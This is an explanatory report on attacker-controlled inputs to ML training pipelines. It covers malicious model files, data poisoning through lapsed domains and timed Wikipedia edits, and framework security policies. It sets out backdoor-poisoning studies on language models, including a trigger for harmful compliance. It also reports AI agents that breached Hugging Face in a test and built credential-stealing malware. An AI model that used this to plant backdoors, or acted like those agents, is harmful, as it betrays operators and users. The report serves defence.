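# Which Inputs to Training and Fine-Tuning Pipelines Are Attacker-Controlled

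## What goes into a training pipeline, and who controls it?

A machine-learning model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that does arithmetic on them. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Most organisations download a model that somebody else has trained and train it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. A training pipeline is the chain of programs that fetches the model and the examples, prepares them, runs the training and saves the result. Many pipelines use one of two frameworks, PyTorch or TensorFlow, which handle the arithmetic and provide tools for loading and saving.

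Much of what a training pipeline reads comes from people its operator doesn't know. An input is attacker-controlled if someone the operator doesn't trust can choose its content. PyTorch's *Security Policy* and TensorFlow's equivalent document both treat a model as a program, so that running a stranger's model means running a stranger's code, and both leave users to decide which models to trust.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a vision-language model for business customers. Such a model takes in images and text and answers in text. The company starts from a public open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the trained weights. It adds images scraped from the web, some of which it collects itself and some of which come from a ready-made dataset that a stranger uploaded to a public hub. It then trains on files that each customer sends in, using a cluster of GPUs (the processors that do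 most of the arithmetic) that it shares with other organisations. One customer, a retailer, wants a model that writes product descriptions from photographs.

### One job, from download to saved model

The retailer's job resembles the one in Google's *Fine-Tune Gemma for Vision Tasks using Hugging Face Transformers and QLoRA*, a public walkthrough for a small open-weight model. The job starts by fetching a checkpoint, a saved file of model weights that sometimes also contains code, a computation graph or settings. The weights in Google's walkthrough are in the safetensors format, which holds tensors (arrays of numbers) and little else. Other checkpoints use pickle, Python's object-saving format. Loading a pickle file rebuilds objects by running instructions stored in the file, so opening one from a stranger can run the stranger's code. PyTorch has a restricted mode, weights-only loading, meant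 to load tensors from a pickle-based file without running arbitrary code.

Some models also need Python code from their publisher because their design is too new for the standard libraries. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million model repositories (1.74%) on Hugging Face, the best-known public hub. The company will probably encounter it more often than that, because the number of new repositories with custom code peaked in months when popular open models came out, and those are the models a fine-tuning business wants.

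Half a dozen smaller files arrive with the weights. The configuration file gives the model's dimensions, and the library uses it to choose which model class to build. The tokenizer files define how to split text into pieces and convert each piece into a number, called a token. A chat template lays out conversations in the form the model expects. It is written in a small templating language, so it is closer to a program than to a setting.

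The ingestion stage of a pipeline fetches, parses and converts outside files before training starts. An image arrives as compressed bytes, and a decoder, usually native code in C or C++, reads the width and height from the file's header and expands the rest into pixels. Google's walkthrough barely has a separate ingestion stage, because the Python process that unpacks the 1,345 product records and their images also trains the model. The same machine holds an access token that can write to the author's account on the hub. This setup is reasonable for a tutorial but poor for a business that takes files from strangers.

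The pipeline then groups examples into batches. Every row of a batch must have the same length, so the software pads shorter examples to match the longest. It can also truncate long examples, but in its documentation for *SFT Trainer*, a widely used fine-tuning tool, Hugging Face advises against doing so by default with vision-language models, because truncation may remove some of an image's tokens and make training fail. Without truncation, whoever wrote the longest example in a batch determines the length of every row. The tool also accepts datasets that are already tokenized, in which case whoever prepared the file chooses the token numbers directly, bypassing the tokenizer.

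The training arithmetic starts at this point. Each step calls a long series of operations such as matrix multiplications and convolutions. A native C++ or GPU routine called an operator kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system kernel, carries out each operation. *IvySyn* (2022) describes the typical architecture, in which framework developers write the core operations in languages like C and C++ for speed and wrap them in Python functions. An operation takes tensors, which hold the data or values computed from it, and operator attributes, which are settings such as stride or axis that the training program, not the data, determines.

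A single GPU is rarely enough for a large training job, so the work is split across many. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) trained a model that reads documents from images on 160 GPUs across 20 machines. One stage ran 40 copies of the model in parallel on batches of 1,280 examples, or 32 per copy. Because each copy trains on different examples, their weights would diverge unless the machines kept exchanging gradients, the computed directions in which to adjust the weights, throughout the job.

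At the end, the pipeline saves the new weights and often uploads them. Saved files can later become inputs. For example, Hugging Face's trainer can resume an interrupted job from an earlier checkpoint by loading the saved weights and optimizer state. Anyone who can alter a checkpoint before it is loaded is therefore a potential attacker.

### What a flaw does, and whether anyone can reach it

Three kinds of failure are common in this subject. Memory corruption happens when native code reads or writes outside its allocated memory, for instance because it did not check a size declared in a file. Denial of service means making a program crash, hang or run out of memory so that nobody can use it. Remote code execution means that an outsider gets a machine to run instructions of their choosing. Memory corruption sometimes leads to remote code execution but often only to a crash, and determining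 which takes skilled work.

Researchers and vendors register such flaws as CVEs. A CVE is a public identifier for one reported software vulnerability, and it does not show that anyone can exploit the flaw in a given deployment. Showing that requires establishing reachability, which means that an attacker with a stated degree of control can make the program run the flawed code with the inputs that trigger the flaw. Suppose a pooling kernel crashes when its stride is zero. The stride is an operator attribute that the company's engineers wrote into the training script, so a retailer who can only send photographs cannot set it to zero.

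*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) classifies flaws specific to deep-learning software and attributes 68.95% of them to missing checks on tensors (their size, shape, value or type) and 28.03% to missing checks on algorithm parameters. Someone who supplies only data cannot trigger most of the parameter flaws. The percentages don't show how many of the tensor flaws that person could trigger, because the flaws are classified by which argument lacked a check and not by who can set it. Many tensors inside a training job come from the program and have shapes that a training image cannot change.

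### Four degrees of control

An attacker's position depends on how much of the input they control. The weakest position is control of values, such as the brightness of pixels or the token numbers in a sentence. An attacker who controls shapes also chooses dimensions, such as the length of a text, the height and width of an image, or the number of images in one example. An attacker who controls file bytes writes the raw file itself, including headers that no legitimate program would produce, and can use it to attack the parser or decoder that opens it. Control of code and configuration is the strongest position, because an attacker who supplies code does not need a software flaw to exploit.

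The field's usual vocabulary is coarser than this. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) lists "training data control" as a single capability, the power to insert or modify training samples. That is enough for studying what a model learns, but it does not separate an attacker's original photo file from the same photo after the company has decoded, resized and re-saved it. That difference determines whether the attacker can use the file to exploit a decoder flaw.

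A publisher's control over data also shrinks as the data moves through the pipeline. One component of DeepSeek-OCR 2 was trained only on images of 768 by 768 and 1024 by 1024 pixels. Anyone who publishes a picture can choose its dimensions, but after resizing in such a pipeline, only the pixel values still come from the publisher. The code that decodes and resizes the picture still handles the original bytes, so it matters where the pipeline has its trust boundary, the point after which the system handles data as if its source were trusted. For the same reason, security engineers like to run decoders in a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, change or contact if an attacker takes it over.

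### Who can write to what

Five outsiders matter to the company:

- The web publisher runs a site that the company scrapes.
- The dataset uploader posts collections of examples to a public hub.
- The model publisher posts checkpoints.
- The fine-tuning customer sends files and perhaps settings.
- The cluster peer is another user of the same cluster, whose programs share its network, storage or machines. The usual word for one customer or team among several on the same infrastructure is tenant.

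*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017), an early study that describes itself as preliminary, lists input, training data and models as its three attack surfaces. It does not treat the fine-tuning customer or the shared cluster as separate surfaces.

How much the customer controls depends on what the company sells. A data-only service is a hosted fine-tuning service whose customers supply examples and a few settings but no code. A code-accepting service runs customers' own scripts or containers. The table assumes a data-only service.

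| Input | Who outside the company can write to it | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint weights | Model publisher | File bytes; code, if the file is a pickle and the loader does not restrict it |
| Python code in the model's repository | Model publisher | Code |
| Configuration, tokenizer and chat template | Model publisher | Configuration, and the bytes of each file |
| Scraped images | Web publisher | File bytes up to the decoder; values afterwards, and shapes unless the pipeline resizes |
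| Scraped captions and page text | Web publisher | Values and shapes (the length of the text) |
| Ready-made public dataset | Dataset uploader | File bytes; code and configuration, if the loader honours scripts or settings in the dataset |
| Customer's training files | Fine-tuning customer | File bytes up to the parser; values and shapes afterwards |
| Customer's job settings | Fine-tuning customer | Configuration, within the limits the company sets |
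| Traffic between training machines | Cluster peer, if the network lets them connect | Message bytes; code, if the receiving program runs what it gets |
| Saved checkpoints on shared storage | Cluster peer with write access | File bytes; code, if the file is a pickle and the loader does not restrict it |
| Training script and operator attributes | Nobody | None |

In a code-accepting service the last row changes completely, since the customer writes the script.

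People do not always stay in these roles. Siddiq and colleagues include in their threat model an attacker who hijacks a respected publisher's account, and another who tampers with a model on its way to the user or in a local cache. Some publishers are themselves malicious. A three-month watch on Hugging Face, which *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites, found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK* how one attacker can plant training examples that make a model memorise more, which helps a partner work out, by querying the finished model, whose records were in the training data. A fine-tuning customer could both plant the examples and query the model.

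### Two different harms

An outsider might want to compromise the company's machine or change what its model does. NIST treats these separately: its taxonomy covers attacks on the statistical workings of models and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to ordinary cybersecurity. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) addresses platform attacks, specifically model files that target the host system rather than the model's predictions.

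Hugging Face was breached in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a processing worker by exploiting two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, one in a loader that ran remote code and one in the handling of a configuration template. The intruder then gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its own AI agents had carried out the intrusion during a security test. In a similar attack on the fine-tuning company, someone could upload a file that lets them read every other customer's data and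 rewrite the model.

Teaching the model bad behaviour takes much less access. Security researchers call this poisoning, and a common aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents where gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents did not create a backdoor, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although they were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

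None of this needs a software flaw. The documents are valid text, the decoder and the kernels work as designed, and no CVE describes the problem, so a fully patched pipeline learns the backdoor as well as an unpatched one. Integrity checks do not help either. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that generates a verifiable record of the materials behind a trained model, and reports that a malicious but valid dataset will evade detection because the system does not check the quality of the data or the intent behind it.

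The two harms also spread differently. If the company trains a separate model for each customer, a retailer that poisons its own files mostly damages its own model, but a poisoned web page that enters the shared image collection can affect every customer's model. A takeover can affect other customers whichever of these inputs it comes through, unless the company has isolated its jobs from one another.

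Recent work has weakened the case for relying on separate inspection of each data source to catch poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A copy of the original model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. They attribute this to the contrast with the clean examples, which lets the model connect the odd behaviour with the name rather than with the task of listing numbers. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and adding only unrelated instruction data did not produce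 it, so mixing will not turn every poisoned file into a backdoor. But fine-tuning companies tend to combine similar data, such as one set of product photographs with another, so a trial run on one supplier's file alone could miss a problem that appears only after the files are merged.

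## How does an outsider get a file into a training pipeline?

A fine-tuning customer gets a file into the pipeline by uploading it and paying the service's fee. Other outsiders have to put their material somewhere the company will later collect it. Researchers have measured the cost of doing so, most carefully for images scraped from the web.

### Buying lapsed web domains

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, partly because redistributing billions of other people's images is expensive and legally awkward. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion such pairs. The list is fixed, but the owner of a web domain controls what its addresses return. Owners often let their registrations lapse, and anyone can then buy the domain and serve different images to the next person who downloads the dataset.

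In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated how much it would cost to buy expired domains that host images in ten datasets. They checked which domains on each dataset's list had expired, which of those were for sale, and how many images each one hosted. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains, with 6.48% for PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, and 0.29% for LAION-2B-en, from 2022. Even a new dataset can include expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

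The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which is part of the list. To test whether controlling images is enough, the team trained an image-text model on LAION-400M after swapping 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in its own copy. The domains hosting those images would have cost $1,000 in total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time, and a variant that aimed to get a harmless image flagged as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

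People were still downloading these datasets. The team bought six domains from each list, returned an error to every request, and logged more than 800 downloads in six months that it could have poisoned. It also looked for signs that somebody had already tried this. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, it found a single domain whose new owner was serving advertisements in place of the original pictures. It found none in LAION-400M. The attack was cheap, but as far as anyone could tell in 2023, nobody had used it.

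### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers on its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which many text datasets include. In 2022 the English edition made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. An attacker who makes a malicious edit shortly before then needs it to survive only briefly, because the snapshot keeps the edit even after a volunteer removes it from the live page.

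About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. Combining that with the timing errors, the team estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions it examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The team made no edits itself, and it expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker's success rate well below these estimates.

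### What maintainers have changed since

The remedy for lapsed domains is a content hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any of its bytes change. The maintainers of six of the datasets began publishing hashes of their images after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests the team had logged.

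Checking hashes discards a lot of usable data, though. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Site owners often re-encode, crop and resize pictures, so requiring an exact match discards over 60% of the images still online, nearly all of them probably harmless. That may be why three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) came without hashes. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can craft an image to match it.

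For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and then applying moderators' corrections. It estimated that editors catch 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

### How much poison is enough

These routes deliver small amounts of material, so their danger depends on how much an attacker needs. The 250-document result comes from a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for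 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The team tested the finished models on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. It counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, not because an attacker would want it. To test a less crude behaviour, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model called Pythia and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the rate depended on how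 the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. The 72 main models had at most 13 billion parameters and did not get the instruction and safety training that a commercial model gets, so the experiments don't show how many of these backdoors would survive in a finished product.

The researchers also skipped the attacker's hardest step by putting the documents straight into the training data. On the Wikipedia estimate above, getting 250 poisoned articles into a training set would take about 3,800 precisely timed edits, which administrators would probably notice. A fine-tuning customer can submit poisoned data directly. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public API, as any paying customer could have. They also point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers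 have studied that route less.

Like poisoning itself, these routes exploit no software flaw, so they have no CVE entries. The buyer of a lapsed domain owns it, anyone may edit Wikipedia, and the download tool fetches whatever the address returns.

### Malicious uploads on public hubs

Model hubs are cheaper still, because anyone can open an account and upload for free. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Hugging Face runs every file through an antivirus program, looks for suspicious modules in pickle files, and uses scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service, added its results to Hugging Face's file pages in October 2025. Kaggle, another large hub, does not publicly document any malware scanning of user-contributed models.

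Estimates of how many uploads are malicious depend heavily on what people count. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models as of April 2025, after scanning 1.41 million repositories, or about one flagged model for every 27 repositories. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* used a stricter test, running 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 and observing their behaviour. It found 23 malicious files, or one in about 3,400, and confirmed each by hand. Much of the gap is probably due to files that contain something risky but don't attack the user.

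JFrog (2026) counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. CIO&Leader, summarising the same research, reports 1.4 million new artifacts on the hub in a year, so the rate was about one in 2,800 if all 495 were among them. That is close to the hand-checked figure, which is probably the better guide to deliberate attacks. The hand-checked figure may still be a little low, because it excludes about 12% of the collected files, which needed outside software to run.

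The number of malicious models seems to be growing, though it started small. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an earlier JFrog scan that flagged around 100 models, some of which other security researchers may have uploaded. SiliconANGLE (2025), also citing JFrog's research, reported a 6.5-fold increase in malicious models during 2024. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four new samples, one of which gave its author remote control of the victim's machine. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the report. These figures exclude malicious datasets, like the one behind the July 2026 intrusion that Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs.

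ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts a campaign that JFrog's researchers described on 24 November 2026. A new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model. Its files collected passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded them and uploaded these credentials to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. Training servers routinely contact Hugging Face, so this traffic would not have looked unusual. The attacker included several ways for the malicious code to run, including a configuration file that pointed the loader to it.

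JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model, directed by someone JFrog could not identify. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run published the agent's own keys. Five hours later the same account, renamed, uploaded a model with no weights. The hub's pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the 13 posed as usable models. Nine held malformed files for probing a tokenizer loader, and two were for storing stolen data, so a count of malicious repositories could include either two or all 13 from this one campaign.

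### Getting someone to load it

A malicious upload does nothing until a pipeline downloads it, and pipelines usually select files by name. On Hugging Face, that name consists of the publisher's account name and the model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team Unit 42, showed that when a publisher deletes its account, a stranger can register the same account name and recreate the model under its old name.

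If a publisher deletes its models, pipelines that use them break, and somebody notices. Moving the models to a new account, as happens after a company merger, is worse because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Pipelines keep working until a stranger registers the old name. The redirect then stops, and the same request returns the stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed in their catalogues after the publishers had gone. On both platforms they gained access to the machine that served the model, although Google's was a container with limited permissions. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google has scanned for orphaned models daily since they reported the problem in February 2025, but Saraf and Balassiano still considered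 the underlying weakness open that September.

An attacker who cannot get the real name can use a similar one. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that reproduced the original's description almost word for word and added instructions to run a script. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names matching one of two automatic patterns. The malware worked only on Windows, so it would not have infected a typical Linux training server, but an engineer's Windows laptop might hold the passwords to that server.

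An attacker can also change a genuine repository after the company has reviewed it, for example by using a publisher's leaked access token, the secret string that lets a program act on the publisher's behalf. JFrog found 17,637 exposed tokens in public software repositories in 2025, and 3,260 of them still worked. Hugging Face tokens were the most likely to still work, at 87%. Some tokens are read-only, so fewer than 87% would have let a finder replace a model's files.

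Unit 42 found a way to replace a victim's model during its upload to Vertex AI. Storage names on Google's cloud are unique worldwide, and Google's software chose a predictable one by default for these uploads. An attacker could register that name first, receive the model, and replace it before Vertex AI loaded it, according to VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison ML Models*.

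The software around the model has the same weakness. In spring 2026, attackers took over the package of PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, for 42 minutes and used it to steal credentials (The Next Web, 2026). Any job that started in that window and installed the newest version would have picked up the compromised package. Using a fixed version number would have prevented this.

### What ordinary processing takes away

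Most pipelines filter, deduplicate and re-encode the files they fetch, and carefully built ones pin them to a fixed version. Engineers do this mainly for quality and repeatability, but it also reduces the uploader's control.

Filtering removes whole examples and leaves the rest unchanged, so the uploader still chooses the contents and length of whatever gets through. But the uploader no longer knows how many documents will arrive. If a filter discards nine in ten, someone who needs 250 documents has to plant 2,500. A filter that scores how natural a text looks would easily catch random tokens. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to filter out, because its examples can be fluent questions and answers.

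Deduplication reduces 250 copies of one document to one. This does little against Souly and colleagues' method, because every document had a different opening and different random tokens. Deduplication can also interfere with a defence that Carlini and colleagues suggest, which is to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. A pipeline that uses both has to count the copies before deleting them.

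Re-encoding an image removes the attacker's control over its file bytes, and resizing removes control over its dimensions. The visible content mostly survives, so an image that shows the wrong object for its caption still does. Re-encoding also changes the file's hash, so a company has to check the file against the maintainer's hash before converting it.

A pipeline can pin a model by requesting it by its commit, an identifier that the hub's version-control system computes from the contents. The pipeline will then reject a stranger's replacement under the same name. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, along with keeping a private copy of the model in sensitive environments. Pinning does not help if the file was already malicious when the company chose it, and it covers only what is in the repository. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing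 site each time it ran, so the attacker could have changed what it did even if a company had pinned the repository.

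## What do TensorFlow and PyTorch promise to defend?

Once a file reaches the training machine, the framework usually opens it or computes with its contents. If the framework's code has a flaw, the developers' response depends partly on whether they consider it a security problem. Their security policy describes which uses are safe and which bugs count as vulnerabilities. They may still fix a bug that falls outside the policy, but they haven't promised to.

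### TensorFlow's rules for data and models

A TensorFlow model is a computation graph, which specifies the operations to run and how data flows between them. TensorFlow's maintainers treat the graph as a program, so they tell users to run a stranger's graph only in a sandbox.

TensorFlow's maintainers are more accommodating about data, and consider it safe to process untrusted files in eight formats: PNG, BMP and GIF images, WAV audio, CSV tables, PROTO (Google's format for structured records), and RAW and RAW_PADDED, which are plain bytes that TensorFlow reads directly as numbers. They chose these formats because of the security history of the libraries that handle them. They advise users to sandbox the processing of every other format, giving the example of a malicious video that exploits a flaw in video-handling code to run the attacker's code.

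The list does not include JPEG. Most of the retailer's product photographs are probably JPEGs, as are many of the images the company scrapes, so a large part of its data falls outside what the maintainers consider safe. Converting everything to PNG first would move the risk to the converter, but the company could run the converter in a sandbox, away from the training job.

The list covers files, which the software turns into tensors and passes to operator kernels. The maintainers apply a different test to these kernels, where memory corruption can count as a security issue only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". A flaw that a hostile customer can trigger by sending data to an honest model can therefore count as a TensorFlow vulnerability, but one that requires a strange model cannot. The rules for data cover training as well as prediction, so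 the maintainers allow for hostile training data but not for hostile models.

In practice the test is stricter than its wording, because the maintainers ask anyone who reports memory corruption in a model to demonstrate an exploit against one of Alphabet's own models on TensorFlow Hub. A flaw that affects only another company's benign model would meet the definition, but the researcher could not supply that demonstration. Writing an exploit also takes much more work than showing a crash, so some real flaws will probably go unreported or get no response.

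TensorFlow 2 normally runs in eager mode, which executes each operation immediately and skips the functions that work out tensor shapes in advance, along with any checks inside them. The maintainers expect this to have little effect on security because an attacker would need to control the model. That is right for a setting such as stride, which the training script fixes, but a customer who supplies data can choose the length of a caption, and sometimes the dimensions of an image, without controlling the model. If the only check on such a shape is in a skipped function, the customer might be able to reach a flaw in the kernel.

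### What TensorFlow used to count

An earlier version of TensorFlow's policy defined vulnerabilities much more broadly. As a general rule, any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or exit uncleanly counted, even if a malicious model triggered it. A matrix multiplication that let someone run arbitrary code was a vulnerability, but a file-writing operation that wrote a file was not, because it was behaving as specified. The policy did not list any safe formats. The maintainers advised sandboxing any part of a system exposed to untrusted input, reasoning that all sufficiently complex software has bugs.

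The two versions would classify bugs in the retailer's job differently:

| Bug | Earlier policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| A malformed PNG corrupts memory in the decoder | Vulnerability | Vulnerability |
| A malformed JPEG corrupts memory in the decoder | Vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |
| A customer's photo makes an honest, widely used model write outside its memory | Vulnerability | Vulnerability, if the attacker can exploit it |
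| A pooling kernel crashes because the training script sets its stride to zero | Vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |
| A stranger's graph overwrites a file, using an operation meant for writing files | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |

Under the earlier rule, anyone could write a short script that passed absurd settings to one operation after another and report every crash. The current rule excludes nearly all of those reports. It also leaves operators to track the JPEG decoder's security separately.

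The maintainers have also become less specific about timing. They used to promise accelerated patches for high-impact flaws, and fixes for every release up to a year old. Now they say they will try to fix problems as soon as possible and will generally release the fixes in quarterly batches.

### PyTorch's shorter list of promises

PyTorch's maintainers define untrusted models to include any that come from an unknown developer or use data from unknown sources, according to the policy that accompanied version 2.6.0. Taken literally, this covers most open-weight models, because their developers train them on text and images from all over the web. It also covers the company's own fine-tuned model if its training data includes scraped images. The maintainers add that trust is a matter of degree.

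They also advise against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even in a sandbox. A fine-tuning company does this when it trains a little-known publisher's model on a customer's confidential files. A sandbox would limit what malicious code could reach, but the code could still read the customer's files.

PyTorch's maintainers prefer safetensors for sharing weights because it is the safest format, though it supports the fewest kinds of content. Their 2.6.0 policy called weights-only loading "secure to our knowledge" but warned that it exposed much more code to attack than safetensors. It also told users never to load an untrusted checkpoint with the weights-only restriction turned off.

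They have since become more cautious. In October 2025 Mikayla Gawarecki, a PyTorch developer, updated the policy to document the limitations of weights-only loading, according to the change history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the guide to saving and loading. The current documentation for *torch.load*, the PyTorch function that opens checkpoints, includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source", although the function now uses weights-only loading by default. In April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts the project, also took on safetensors, the alternative that Hugging Face had developed, as reported in SecurityBrief New Zealand's *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models* (2026).

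The PyTorch 2.6.0 policy has much less about data. It names no image or audio formats and has no equivalent of TensorFlow's test for flaws in operations. The maintainers recommend giving the model few permissions, keeping libraries up to date, and checking inputs for prompt injection (text written to make a model act against its operator's wishes). Only the limited permissions and the updates help against a malformed image. The gap may exist because PyTorch leaves most image decoding to companion libraries such as torchvision.

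It is also harder to tell what PyTorch's maintainers would accept as a vulnerability. They exclude every topic in the policy's section on using PyTorch securely, including untrusted inputs. Read literally, this would exclude a photograph that corrupts memory inside an ordinary model. They more likely mean to exclude the risks of ignoring their advice, because they do accept some reports on the same topics. The section also covers weights-only loading, yet PyTorch published a security advisory when Ji'an Zhou found a critical flaw in that feature. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, references the advisory.

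The policy for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, shares some of the same wording and has a similar exclusion, but it is stricter about models. PyTorch's maintainers ask users to "prefer" a sandbox for untrusted models, while llama.cpp's maintainers tell them to always use one. Llama.cpp's maintainers also warn that the libraries that convert images and audio vary in security, which matters to a company fine-tuning vision-language models. They are volunteers and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

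### The argument over Keras's safe mode

Keras, a programming interface closely tied to TensorFlow, has a `safe_mode` option, on by default, that is supposed to block code hidden in certain layers of a saved model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano, describes several ways around it. In one, Keras ignored a user's request for safe mode, without warning, when loading a file in the older HDF5 format.

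The researchers reported this to Google's open-source security team, which declined to fix it. The team said it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, and advised, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." It added that the Keras developers might disagree. They did, and Keras 3.11.3 extended safe mode to the older format.

Keras and TensorFlow have continued to differ on what counts as a vulnerability. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists a flaw in Keras 3.13.0 that let a malicious model run code despite safe mode. It also lists a vulnerability in which a model file of 100 to 400 kilobytes declares an array of 50 million by 50 million numbers, which would need about 10 petabytes of memory at four bytes per number. TensorFlow's maintainers don't count it as a vulnerability when a model exhausts a server's resources,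 because they think operators can handle that with rate limits and automatic restarts. A company that uses both projects could therefore have to protect its TensorFlow servers against a kind of attack that counts as a vulnerability in Keras.

### Who should protect users from a malicious model?

Digregorio and colleagues examined model loading in five frameworks and concluded that most address the risks only partially, often by shifting responsibility to the user. They accept that weights-only loading reduces the risk. However, the user still has to get the model's code from somewhere, and if that source is malicious, restricting the weights file makes no difference. Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, shifts responsibility more directly by showing users the untrusted components in a file and having them approve each one. The researchers found two ways to get dangerous operations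 past that review.

The maintainers' main reply is that a general-purpose framework cannot also be a sandbox. In the earlier policy, TensorFlow's maintainers compared the framework to the Python interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives. People don't generally consider it a flaw in Python that a malicious script can delete files. TensorFlow's operations can likewise read and write files, use the network and start other programs, and researchers rely on that flexibility.

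A framework could permit only a short list of harmless operations. TensorFlow's maintainers considered this possible in theory but still recommended a sandbox. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, works roughly this way, and Digregorio and colleagues think it makes running arbitrary code unlikely. But ONNX suits finished models much better than training, so a fine-tuning company that relied on it would lose some of the flexibility it needs.

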